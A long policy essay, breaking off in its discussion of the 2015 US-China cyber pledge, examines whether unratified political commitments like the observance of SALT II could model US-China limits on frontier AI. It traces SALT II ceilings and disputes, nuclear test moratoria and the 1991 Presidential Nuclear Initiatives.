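# Politically binding but unratified restraint as a model for international AI agreements

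## What an unratified commitment is and why it is proposed for AI

Unratified restraint means that states keep within stated limits although no ratified treaty requires them to. Ratification is a state's formal acceptance that a signed treaty legally binds it. A US president can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators voting approve. Governments have limited weapons without ratifying a treaty. No one yet knows whether rivals, especially the United States and China, could limit artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. Their executive branches would make the promises without legislative approval, and no court would enforce them.

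The main precedent is SALT II, a treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that capped the long-range missiles and bombers of the United States and the Soviet Union. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan six months later, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the Senate never took the treaty up again. Each government then said it would observe the terms as long as the other did. Both largely kept to them until November 1986, although Ronald Reagan accused Moscow of violations from 1984 on, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the treaty.

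### Five forms of restraint

States can restrain themselves in forms that run from full legal obligation down to silence. In order of legal weight:

- A ratified treaty binds the state under international law and, in the American case, has passed the Senate. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited US and Soviet missile defences, is an example.
- An executive agreement also binds the United States under international law, but the president concludes it without the two-thirds vote. The SALT I Interim Agreement, signed on the same day as the ABM Treaty, was a five-year stopgap that Congress approved by ordinary statute.
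- A politically binding commitment is a promise between governments that they intend to keep but that creates no obligation under international law. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, leaders of thirty-five states declared "their determination to act in accordance with the provisions" of a text that ran to sixty printed pages, as *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* notes. A promise without legal force can still be long and detailed.
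- Parallel unilateral statements are separate declarations by two governments that each will keep to a limit as long as the other does. Carter and Brezhnev made such statements in 1980. Nobody signed anything new; both men pointed to a text that already existed.
- Tacit restraint is holding back, and watching others hold back, without any promise. The nuclear-armed states have not used their weapons in war since 1945, and no general treaty obliges them to refrain.

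The American terms follow Mulligan (2023), *International Law and Agreements*, a Congressional Research Service guide. In international law, "treaty" covers any binding agreement, including the SALT I Interim Agreement, which is not a treaty in the American sense.

An executive agreement differs from a political commitment in the parties' intention, which a document's title does not reliably show. US regulations in the eCFR (the federal government's online code) count an undertaking as an international agreement only if the parties intend it to be legally binding. The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises American negotiators to write "should" or "intend to" where a treaty would use "shall", and to refer to "participants" instead of "parties". It also cautions that the United States considers some of its memoranda of understanding binding.

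The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, is working on its own definition of a non-legally binding international agreement. In June 2026 its drafting committee provisionally defined one as a written agreement that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law, as the committee's chair explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026). That covers a text like the Helsinki Final Act. It would probably exclude what Carter and Brezhnev did on SALT II in 1980, since two separate statements are hardly a written agreement. A commitment modelled closely on that precedent may therefore fall outside the definition.

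### Legal force and legislative approval

Whether a promise is legally binding is a separate question from whether a legislature approved it. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War was binding, but the president made it under his own constitutional powers, without a vote of Congress. Congress can also insist on examining a promise that has no legal force. A 2015 statute required the executive to notify Congress of any nuclear agreement with Iran, binding or not, so that members could quickly consider whether to disapprove it.

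An AI accord could therefore skip the Senate and still bind both states in law. SALT II is mostly relevant to the weaker case, in which a promise has neither legal force nor legislative approval, though it doesn't fit that case exactly. A state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join, so the United States and the Soviet Union had a limited legal obligation to each other for a time. An AI pledge that began as a pair of political statements would not carry even that obligation.

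### What there is to restrain

As a working definition, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing definitions and concludes that none has general agreement. The definition from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Another covers models with capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and some governments define frontier AI by the amount of computation used in training.

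The choice of definition matters in an agreement between rivals because a relative definition changes with every new release, and one based on danger requires both sides to trust the same tests. A definition based on computation at least uses a quantity that both could, in principle, count.

Developers create a model in a training run, a long computation in which many chips adjust the model's internal values, called model weights, until it performs well on its training data. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and, unlike with a missile, copy it. Compute is the processing power needed to train or run a model, counted in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

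Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a system that needs nine times the permitted compute today would fit under the same limit in two years.

Most proposals involve some mix of caps, pauses, bans on uses and duties to notify. A cap on training limits the compute that a developer may use to train one model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, bases his analysis on such a cap and points out that it would not halt AI development, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models trained within the limit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains come increasingly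 from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more compute to produce an answer. A cap that counted only the compute used in initial training would not cover these techniques.

A pause goes further because developers stop building more capable systems for a set time or until some condition is met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a very strict version, in which the United States and China lead a coalition that prevents any advance toward AI that surpasses human intelligence.

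Bans on uses prohibit particular applications of AI without restricting its development. The usual example is a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping committed in late 2024 to leaving the launch decision to humans, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. A summit on military AI had adopted a similar non-binding declaration that September, but China did not sign it, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

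Under a duty to notify, a government must tell the other side about certain events in advance or as they happen. SALT II required this for certain missile test launches. An AI agreement might require it for very large training runs or serious accidents.

### Why anyone would go around the Senate

The plainest reason for proposing an unratified commitment is that a minority of the Senate can block a treaty. The Constitution requires that "two thirds of the Senators present concur", so thirty-four senators out of a hundred are enough to stop one. The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement* quotes the clause.

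The other reason is delay, and Mulligan gives examples of how long it can last. The United States ratified the Genocide Convention almost forty years after its adoption. A maritime boundary agreement with Cuba went to the Senate in 1978 and still lacked approval in 2023, so the executive branch kept it in operation through a series of two-year executive agreements.

These cases were slow, though, and they are a poor guide to how long ratification takes when a treaty has the votes. The ABM Treaty entered into force little more than four months after it was signed. Even with SALT II, most of the delay came before the treaty reached the Senate. Negotiators took from November 1972 to June 1979 to agree on a text, and the Senate had it for about six months before Carter asked it to postpone consideration. Skipping ratification would not have shortened those six and a half years of negotiation.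 A less formal commitment might also take less time to negotiate, since governments may haggle less over wording that isn't legally binding, but SALT II is not evidence for that. The two sides had a detailed text to observe because they had been negotiating a treaty.

With AI, even a modest delay could be harmful. Finke assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a year in the Senate would last longer than that lead. He also expects governments to revise their views of risks and benefits faster for AI than in other fields, and so to prefer commitments they can leave.

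Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 per cent of US international agreements are executive agreements, which presidents conclude without submitting them to the Senate as treaties. Non-binding instruments require even less formal approval. The State Department has published its legal basis for the more significant ones since late 2023, and in every case up to July 2026 that basis was the president's constitutional powers alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). These instruments include a memorandum with Iran from June 2026 and a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI.

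Talks between Washington and Beijing seem to be heading the same way. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the process to last at least a year or two and to produce something other than a single arms-control treaty.

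The drawback of an unratified commitment is that a president can abandon it without anyone else's vote. Reagan did so in a statement on 26 May 1986, when he renounced the SALT limits as a standard for American forces.

It is unclear how much ratification would add. Finke considers a hypothetical signed agreement between China and the NATO members, and still concludes that reputation would be the great powers' main reason to comply, unless each could shut down the other's AI infrastructure. If he is right, states would comply with a ratified AI treaty for much the same reason as they would keep an unratified promise. The counter-argument is that a country stakes more of its reputation on a public two-thirds vote than on a press statement.

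### What a Cold War case can show

Writers on AI policy often turn to nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it and collects serious objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are one class of weapon, while AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy. Software is hard to detect and monitor. Private companies do most of the work on AI, and it moves faster than nuclear technology ever did. Governments also lack a shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

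Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. Some authors borrow concepts from it. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power deters the other from seeking dominance by being able to attack the infrastructure that the other would need. Others look for warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to entrench US dominance. A rival would probably take the same view of an AI agreement that froze one side's lead. Old proposals for sweeping international control also make it easier to discuss ambitious ones now.

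This favourable verdict comes partly from how Hatz chose her material. She included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case and excluded those that discussed the analogy without working through a case or a theory, so it is not surprising that the writers she reviewed found the analogy useful. The arms-control treaties she lists as models (on intermediate-range missiles, strategic arms, chemical weapons and biological weapons) were also all ratified, so her review largely leaves out unratified restraint.

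Hatz raises a deeper problem, drawn from the historical studies in her sample. We can't observe what would have happened without a commitment, and one case is very little evidence. Both limits apply to SALT II. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*, the treaty would have required the Soviet Union to give up roughly 270 missile launchers and bombers, while American forces were below the ceiling and could have grown. The United States may have observed the treaty partly because of its promise, or it may simply have had no wish to build more.

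The SALT II case shows that such restraint is possible, since two hostile governments stayed largely within stated limits for about seven and a half years without a ratified treaty. It doesn't establish how often such promises hold, or whether one about AI would. Judging that requires evidence on how SALT II worked in detail, how other unratified restraints ended, what US and Chinese law allows, and why states keep promises that no court enforces. Statistics on large numbers of agreements, surveys of public opinion, and the short record of AI commitments are also relevant, as is technical evidence on what each side could check about the other's AI and how soon a limit would go out of date.

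## How SALT II was observed without ratification

The two governments had an unusually exact text to keep to. The signed treaty, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, mostly counts launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes that hold missiles. It treats one kind of missile separately, the kind that carries several warheads, each aimed at its own target. Such a missile has "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles", or MIRVs. The main ceilings sat one inside another:

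| Ceiling | What counted towards it |
|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 during 1981 | All launchers of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, heavy bombers, and air-launched ballistic missiles |
| 1,320 | MIRVed missiles (by launcher, or singly if air-launched) plus heavy bombers equipped with cruise missiles of more than 600 km range |
| 1,200 | MIRVed missiles alone |
| 820 | Launchers of MIRVed intercontinental missiles, which are based on land |

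The final text of SALT II set a combined limit of 1,320 on MIRVed missile launchers and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Some summaries mistakenly leave out the bombers, which is easy to do because the outline that Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok in 1974 put the same number on "MIRV systems", as the Federation of American Scientists records. A country with the full 1,200 MIRVed missile launchers could have 120 of these bombers, and had to give up a launcher for each additional one. The United States eventually broke the limits over this trade.

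The treaty allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. It prohibited deliberate concealment from the other side's national technical means (its satellites, radars and listening posts). It was to expire on 31 December 1985, by which time the negotiators hoped to have replaced it. A protocol that banned mobile intercontinental missiles, among other things, was to expire four years earlier.

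### The promises and how their terms changed

In 1980 Carter promised to comply with SALT II if Moscow did too. In May 1982, shortly before new talks on strategic arms reductions (START) began, Reagan pledged instead not to "undercut" SALT II or the expired SALT I Interim Agreement as long as Moscow showed equal restraint. According to a paper in the Reagan Library, the Soviet Union made the same policy commitment. "Not undercut" is looser than "comply", since a government can depart from a detail and deny that it has undercut the whole treaty. American forces still stayed within the treaty's numerical limits.

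In *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1986) explained that he had wanted an atmosphere in which serious negotiations could take place. He never claimed that the limits were good. The pledge therefore depended on the talks as well as on Soviet forces, as he had said explicitly in 1985.

On 10 June 1985, after two reports to Congress accusing Moscow of violations, Reagan extended the policy and attached more conditions. He would decide each future case by whether the Soviet Union was correcting its violations, reversing its military build-up and negotiating seriously in Geneva. SALT II did not require a reversal of the build-up and set no standard for progress in Geneva, so Moscow could have stayed within every ceiling and still failed Reagan's test. Changing the treaty's terms would have required an agreed amendment if it had been in force,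 but without ratification each government could revise its own promise whenever it liked.

The Soviet government accused Washington of gradually "crawling" out of the treaty instead of renouncing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

The treaty's end date passed without immediate change. In April 1986, nearly four months later, Speakes (1986) said in *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes* that the United States was still following the policy of June 1985. The renunciation came the next month, on 26 May according to the Federation of American Scientists, though the renunciation statement is dated 27 May.

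Reagan replaced the SALT limits with a weaker promise. He publicly promised that American deployments of strategic delivery vehicles (missile launchers and bombers) and of ballistic missile warheads would not exceed Soviet ones, unless the threat changed significantly. The secret order behind the announcement, *National Security Decision Directive 227* (Office of the Historian), contains the same promise without the condition about the threat.

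American forces were still within the ceilings on the day of the announcement. They exceeded them six months and a day later, on 28 November 1986, when the United States deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped with cruise missiles. Reagan was following the bomber schedule rather than the treaty's withdrawal clause, but Moscow got about as much warning as the six months' notice that a ratified treaty would have required.

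Between May and November, the Soviet Union responded through diplomacy. Two days after the announcement, it proposed cutting both sides' offensive strategic weapons by half, with conditions, according to congressional sources cited by the Los Angeles Times (1986). It also asked for a special session of the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled compliance questions. There the Americans again invited the Soviets to join what Reagan called an interim framework of mutual restraint, and the Soviets declined, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*.

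It is harder to establish from American sources whether Soviet forces stayed within the ceilings after November. Directive 260, which Reagan's staff distributed in February 1987, predicted that the Soviet Union would flight-test at least three new intercontinental missiles within three years. It did not accuse Moscow of a new breach of the ceilings, but that is poor evidence of Soviet restraint, because the directive left SALT II out of its detailed findings on the ground that the United States had put the treaty behind it.

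### What each side gave up

For about six years, the United States could comply with the MIRV ceilings without giving anything up. By Reagan's figures, it had roughly 1,050 launchers for MIRVed missiles in 1979, about 150 below the limit. New Trident submarines gradually used up the difference. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported that the next one, the USS *Alaska* with its 24 missiles, might put the United States in deliberate violation for the first time.

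Reagan (1985) avoided that by promising to dismantle an older submarine armed with Poseidon missiles when the *Alaska* put to sea. This was the USS *Sam Rayburn*. In May 1986, as the USS *Nevada* prepared for sea trials, he ordered the retirement of two more Poseidon boats. The three Poseidon submarines had 16 launch tubes each and the two new Trident submarines had 24 each, so the United States retired 48 tubes and added 48.

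The United States stayed only narrowly under the ceiling of 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles. If the 131st bomber took the combined total past 1,320, the country must by then have had 1,190 of these launchers. That implies it had 1,198 after the *Alaska* replaced the *Sam Rayburn*, and would have had 1,214 if it had kept the older boat. Keeping the two Poseidons in 1986 would have brought the count to 1,222. The United States would not have stayed two launchers under the ceiling by accident, so the ceiling clearly affected American decisions in those two years.

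It is less clear how much the United States sacrificed. Reagan said that the navy had long planned to retire the two submarines retired in 1986 once their reactor cores ran out, and that he would have refuelled them if he had thought it worth the money. That leaves the *Sam Rayburn* as the best candidate for a real loss, but Poindexter told Reagan in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* that the navy was converting it to a moored training ship. The retirements also served both SALT I and SALT II. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Planning Group Meeting*, from 1986, record a warning that the new Trident would also exceed the SALT I ceiling on submarine missiles unless other systems were retired.

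Less evidence is available for the Soviet side. Congress asked for a comparison of what each country had dismantled, and Reagan sent a classified report in June 1986 and an unclassified version in August, but his covering letters give no launcher numbers. Gertz (1986), a press account of American intelligence claims, reported that the Soviet Union had dismantled some launchers of its old SS-11 missile while deploying the newer SS-25. Moscow also argued that it had converted some old Bison bombers into tankers, according to The Press' *Arms experts fault report* (1985). These accounts suggest that the Soviet Union, like the United States, retired old systems as new ones arrived, but they are not detailed enough to show how many it retired in total.

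Better evidence of Soviet restraint is that the build-up stopped just short of SALT II's limits. According to Reagan's statement, the Soviet Union had about 600 launchers for MIRVed intercontinental missiles in 1979, and about 750 for all MIRVed ballistic missiles. By 1986 the larger total had grown by some 450, and both figures were within a few launchers of their ceilings, 820 and 1,200. These figures are more credible because they come from a president who was arguing that Moscow could not be trusted.

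### The reductions that did not happen

The treaty lowered the overall ceiling to 2,250 on 1 January 1981 and gave each side until the end of that year to finish dismantling the excess. The Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers at signature, so it would have had to remove 254, slightly fewer than the Arms Control Association's rough figure of 270.

The Soviet Union did not make the cuts SALT II called for, but the American government did not treat this as a violation. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 202* (1985) interpreted the Soviet promise as a cap at the existing level of 2,504 launchers and bombers, and accused Moscow of exceeding it. The press account by Gertz gives the Soviet total as between 2,522 and 2,544. It mistakenly calls these warheads, of which the Soviet Union had thousands more.

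If those figures are right, the excess was between 18 and 40, or at most 1.6 per cent. An excess that small could depend on how one classified a few dozen ageing bombers. But the Soviet force was still at least 272 above the treaty's reduced limit of 2,250. The political commitment kept the total roughly frozen but did not secure the reduction, which was the treaty's most demanding requirement for the Soviet Union.

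The treaty's drafting helps explain the loss of the reductions. Each side was to dismantle weapons under procedures that the Standing Consultative Commission would agree on, and the first deadlines ran from entry into force. Governments can observe a ceiling by not building more weapons, but a reduction requires them to start destroying weapons, and neither government had a binding date or a completed exchange of ratifications to point to. This is a reasonable inference from the text, but officials are not on record as saying it.

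The ceilings counted launchers and not warheads, so they left a great deal of room for growth in destructive power. The number of Soviet ballistic missile warheads rose within those ceilings, but Reagan gave two different figures for the starting number. His statement of 27 May put it at about 7,000 when the treaty was signed and over 9,000 in 1986, which implies growth of a little under 30 per cent. Three weeks later, in a letter at the Reagan Library (1986), he gave the starting figure as about 5,000, which implies that the number nearly doubled.

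Restraint on numbers also did not slow the improvement of weapons. *Nuclear weapons*, a chapter by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on the events of 1985, found that both countries kept improving the quality of their weapons that year even as they proposed deep cuts.

### Accusations without a judge

The most serious dispute concerned the SS-25, a mobile Soviet missile with a single warhead. Moscow had already used its allowance of one new type of missile on the SS-24, and it presented the SS-25 as a permitted modification of the older SS-13. The SS-25's mobility was not in itself a breach, because the ban on mobile missiles was in the protocol meant to end in 1981.

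Under an agreed statement attached to the treaty, in NTI's *SALT II Text* (1979), a missile was new if it differed from existing ones in its number of stages or type of propellant, or by more than five per cent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight (the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them). Directive 202 concluded from nearly three years of Soviet tests that the SS-25's throw-weight made it a forbidden new type.

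American officials also argued that the SS-25 would break the treaty even if it were an existing type of missile, as the Soviets claimed. For certain existing single-warhead missiles, the treaty required the re-entry vehicle, which carries the warhead, to make up at least half the throw-weight. This stopped a country from testing a missile with one small warhead and adding more later. According to the directive, the SS-25's warhead was too light to meet this requirement. The Soviet spokesman Vladimir Lomeiko denied that any deployment had breached the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact* reported.

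The dispute over encrypted test data was harder to settle, even in principle. A missile under test transmits radio signals, called telemetry, that report on its performance, and each side monitored the other's. The treaty allowed encryption unless it impeded verification, but the monitoring side couldn't easily prove that it had been impeded, because it didn't know what the signals contained. The United States called the encryption during SS-25 tests deliberate obstruction. The two disputes were connected, because the encrypted data bore on whether the missile was new.

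Directive 227 also ordered the Defense Department to preserve options for withholding American data and to recommend a policy on encrypting American telemetry, with an exception for one new submarine missile. It prohibited any public statement about these preparations, which Reagan was making while publicly condemning Soviet encryption.

Some of the other charges were weaker. According to Directive 202, the evidence on whether the banned SS-16 missile had been deployed was ambiguous. One American official told reporters that the public version of the December 1985 findings was a "political document" that did not give a balanced picture, according to The Press. The SS-25 finding looks the most solid because it rests on a numerical test and years of observation, although the supporting measurements were secret.

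All these arguments went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union had set up in December 1972 for the SALT I agreements. It was therefore already working when SALT II failed to enter into force. Under SALT II, it was to consider ambiguous situations, agree on procedures for dismantling weapons and maintain a shared count of each side's forces. It could not rule on who was right, and any change required both governments to agree.

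Directive 202 records that American officials had raised all the reported issues with Moscow except two sensitive ones, and that Soviet officials continued to claim complete compliance. The two sides did sign an understanding in June 1985 about using air-defence equipment during missile-defence tests, a question that arose under the ABM Treaty. They could also meet in the commission after Reagan's renunciation. Djerejian (1986), in *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary for Foreign Affairs Djerejian*, announced that Washington was ready to answer Soviet questions there from about 22 July.

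### Congress and the ceilings

Congress remained interested in the treaty after the Senate set it aside. The 1986 defence legislation required reports on what would happen with and without SALT limits. Reagan (1985) told Congress that his June 1985 policy recognised Congress's "recent views" and could win bipartisan support.

After Reagan renounced SALT II, members of Congress tried to keep him within its limits. GovInfo's *Arms Control*, an index to the Congressional Record, lists a concurrent resolution, which has no legal force, on adherence to the treaty's numerical sublimits under 18 and 19 June 1986. Members also voted in 1986 and 1987 on tying defence funds to the ceilings. This was a more serious threat, because a president can't deploy weapons that Congress refuses to pay for. A funding limit needs only a simple majority in each chamber, although the president can veto it. Congress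 could therefore in principle have given the ceilings some domestic legal force without the two-thirds Senate vote that ratification needed, but it did not do so in time to stop the deployment of the 131st bomber.

### Why the restraint lasted

The United States observed SALT II largely because the limits required little change to its existing plans. Reagan complained that the United States had, and planned, only 550 launchers for MIRVed intercontinental missiles when the treaty allowed 820, so that limit was easy to keep. The 1,200 ceiling became a constraint only in 1985, so the MIRV ceilings forced a choice on Washington in less than two of the seven and a half years of observance.

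For the Soviet Union the same explanation is plausible but unproven. Soviet forces may have stopped just below 820 and 1,200 because of the promise, or Soviet negotiators may have secured ceilings that matched what their military intended to build anyway. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report*, Reagan (1986) leaned towards the second view, writing that without SALT II the Soviets "would not necessarily expand their forces significantly" beyond existing projections, since they already had more than enough. But he had just abandoned the limits and had reason to play down the consequences, so his letter can't settle the matter, though Soviet planning documents might.

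There is also evidence that ageing weapons made compliance easier, at least on the American side. Two of the three submarines were leaving service anyway, just when a new submarine would otherwise have broken a ceiling.

Fear of a Soviet build-up is harder to find in these documents. If Washington had stayed within the limits mainly because Soviet factories could produce missiles faster, the administration would probably have said in 1986 that leaving was dangerous, but it said roughly the opposite. Reagan did promise not to exceed Soviet totals and said he wanted to minimise incentives for further Soviet growth, so he evidently gave some thought to how Moscow might react. That fear may have influenced how he left the limits more than his decision to leave them.

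Allied and congressional pressure probably helped to extend the policy in 1985. Reagan also consulted key allies and members of Congress before the 1986 decision to renounce it. His administration disliked SALT II and had little other reason to take such care over leaving it. An undated options paper at the Reagan Library presented continued compliance as leaving open the possibility of exceeding the limits later. Not all outside critics demanded an immediate exit. *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, the conservative Heritage Foundation's advice on the approaching expiry, accepted compliance if Moscow fully matched it. But the pressure did not prevent the renunciation, and the record does not show how much longer it made the policy last.

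### Why it ended

In June 1985 and again in May 1986, a new Trident submarine was about to take the United States over a SALT II ceiling. Although Reagan believed that Moscow was cheating, he retired older submarines both times to stay within the limit. In 1986, he also announced that he would not do so again.

Reagan's hostility to SALT II can't by itself explain why he stopped observing it, because he had called the treaty flawed in 1982 and still observed it for four years. But his hostility meant that he did not defend the policy as other reasons to abandon it accumulated.

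Directive 260 calls Soviet noncompliance the "primary reason" for the decision to stop observing SALT II. Yet the administration had first reported violations to Congress in January 1984 and kept the policy for more than two years afterwards. During 1985, however, the SS-25 went from testing to deployment, which made the alleged breach much harder to reverse. Citing noncompliance also put the blame on Moscow, so an administration that wanted to leave for other reasons would probably have cited it anyway.

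The United States continued to observe SALT II for almost eleven months after its expiry date, but expiry weakened the case for doing so. Reagan pointed out that the treaty would have lapsed even if the Senate had approved it, and anyone defending the limits in 1986 had to explain why they should continue past the treaty's own end date. A political promise to observe an agreement with a fixed end date needs renewing, and neither government had a replacement treaty ready.

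New weapons reaching the treaty's ceiling best explain the timing of the US decisions. Those of 1985 and 1986 followed the schedule for new submarines, and the breach followed the schedule for bombers. Reagan could still have offset the 131st bomber by retiring one launcher for a MIRVed missile, and another for each bomber after that, but he said explicitly that he would go ahead without doing so. Offsetting would have meant retiring more launchers as more bombers arrived, and the United States might not always have had a worn-out submarine to retire.

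The treaty's expiry, the deployment of the SS-25 and the disappointing talks after the Geneva summit of November 1985 all fell in the eleven months between Reagan's two decisions. With only one president and one treaty to study, it is impossible to tell which of these events would have been enough on its own to change his policy.

In the statement renouncing SALT II, Reagan also called a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk a "clear violation". The radar violated the ABM Treaty, which was ratified, yet he did not renounce that treaty. Ratification may have made the difference, and he did list SALT II's unratified status among his reasons for leaving. But the ABM Treaty also differed from SALT II in having no end date, and no American bomber or submarine was about to take the country past its limits. The comparison is consistent with the view that ratification makes a promise harder to abandon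 after an alleged violation, but is too weak to establish it.

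## Other unratified restraints and how they ended

Governments have observed many other limits without a ratified treaty in force, some for longer than SALT II and some for less time. Of the six compared here, one faded within two or three years and another has lasted thirty. Five concern nuclear weapons or nuclear technology, and the sixth is a pledge between the United States and China about hacking.

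### Two halts to nuclear testing

The first halt in nuclear testing began in 1958 without any agreed text. In March the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, just after finishing a series of explosions. The United States and Britain held large test series through the summer. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were to open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped.

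The promise weakened at the end of 1959, when Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing and committed only to giving notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union ended the halt after two years and ten months by beginning a new series of tests. It had clearly been preparing them while its diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The United States responded with an underground test two weeks later but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962.

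Each side monitored the other with its own seismographs and with aircraft that collected radioactive dust. These methods would almost certainly detect a large explosion in the atmosphere but might miss a small one underground. Experts from both blocs had designed an international network of monitoring posts in 1958, but it was never built. There was also no agreed definition of a test. During the halt, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory secretly ran experiments with minute nuclear yields, which American officials decided did not count as tests.

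The present halt in nuclear testing has lasted more than ten times as long. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, the United States in September 1992 and China in July 1996. Each government declared its own moratorium. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, would make the halt legally binding, but it can't enter into force until all 44 states it names have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. By September 2026, 179 of the 188 signatories had ratified it, according to *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. The United States and China had not ratified it.

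Compliance is easier to check than it was in 1958 because the treaty's worldwide network of monitoring stations already operates, even though the treaty is not in force. Doubt remains about very small explosions. A bomb set off in a large underground cavity sends out a much weaker seismic signal than one packed tightly into rock, as MK's *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026) explains. American officials allege that China secretly carries out these muffled, or "decoupled", tests, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026).

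Both the United States and Russia have strained the moratoria. In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty, saying this would restore the balance with the United States. In October 2025 Donald Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries and claimed that Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan were all testing. It was unclear what he had ordered. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) noted that he had addressed the order to the wrong department, that some people thought it meant testing missiles rather than setting off nuclear explosions, and that later statements by his vice president and defence secretary did not clarify it.

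Neither country appears to have resumed explosive tests by mid-November 2026. The Russian foreign ministry repeated in September that Russia was keeping its moratorium and would respond if the United States or another signatory tested. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* reported that Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian diplomat, urged all nuclear-armed states to keep their moratoriums but said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out new tests.

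The closest thing to an American test was an experiment that the US nuclear security agency announced around 1 October. The experiment set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of decoupled tests. The Ukrainian outlet TSN reported it under a headline about sudden nuclear tests in the United States (*У США почалися раптові ядерні випробування*), although the article itself described chemical explosives.

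The United States has a selfish reason to keep its moratorium on nuclear testing. It carried out more than a thousand tests before 1992 and so has more data than any other country. The specialists interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) say that if it resumed testing, other countries would follow and could use their tests to catch up.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take short-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He had not negotiated these steps, but he called on the Soviet Union to match them. Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar pledges, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended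 them for Russia in January 1992. The American and Russian pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

The American and Soviet Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 had no common text, inspections or end date, yet both governments retired thousands of warheads. Unratified promises can evidently produce cuts when each side wants to be rid of the weapons, although SALT II did not. By 1991 the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and Germany had reunited, so American short-range nuclear shells in Germany no longer had an obvious target. The Soviet state was also falling apart, which gave Bush an urgent reason to want its warheads back in secure storage.

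The lack of checks has mattered more over time. American officials have long doubted that Russia finished what it promised, and neither side can settle the argument without inspections. In 2026, the State Department official responsible for arms control cited Russian short-range weapons as one reason New START no longer served the United States. The United States is also moving away from its own commitments under the initiatives by developing a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines.

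### Two promises made in 2015

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to help its companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. Obama's officials had spent the preceding weeks preparing sanctions on Chinese firms, which gave Xi a reason to agree. The two governments set up a regular ministerial dialogue but did not agree on a way to verify compliance. American intelligence agencies and private security firms watched for intrusions and tried to identify who was behind them.

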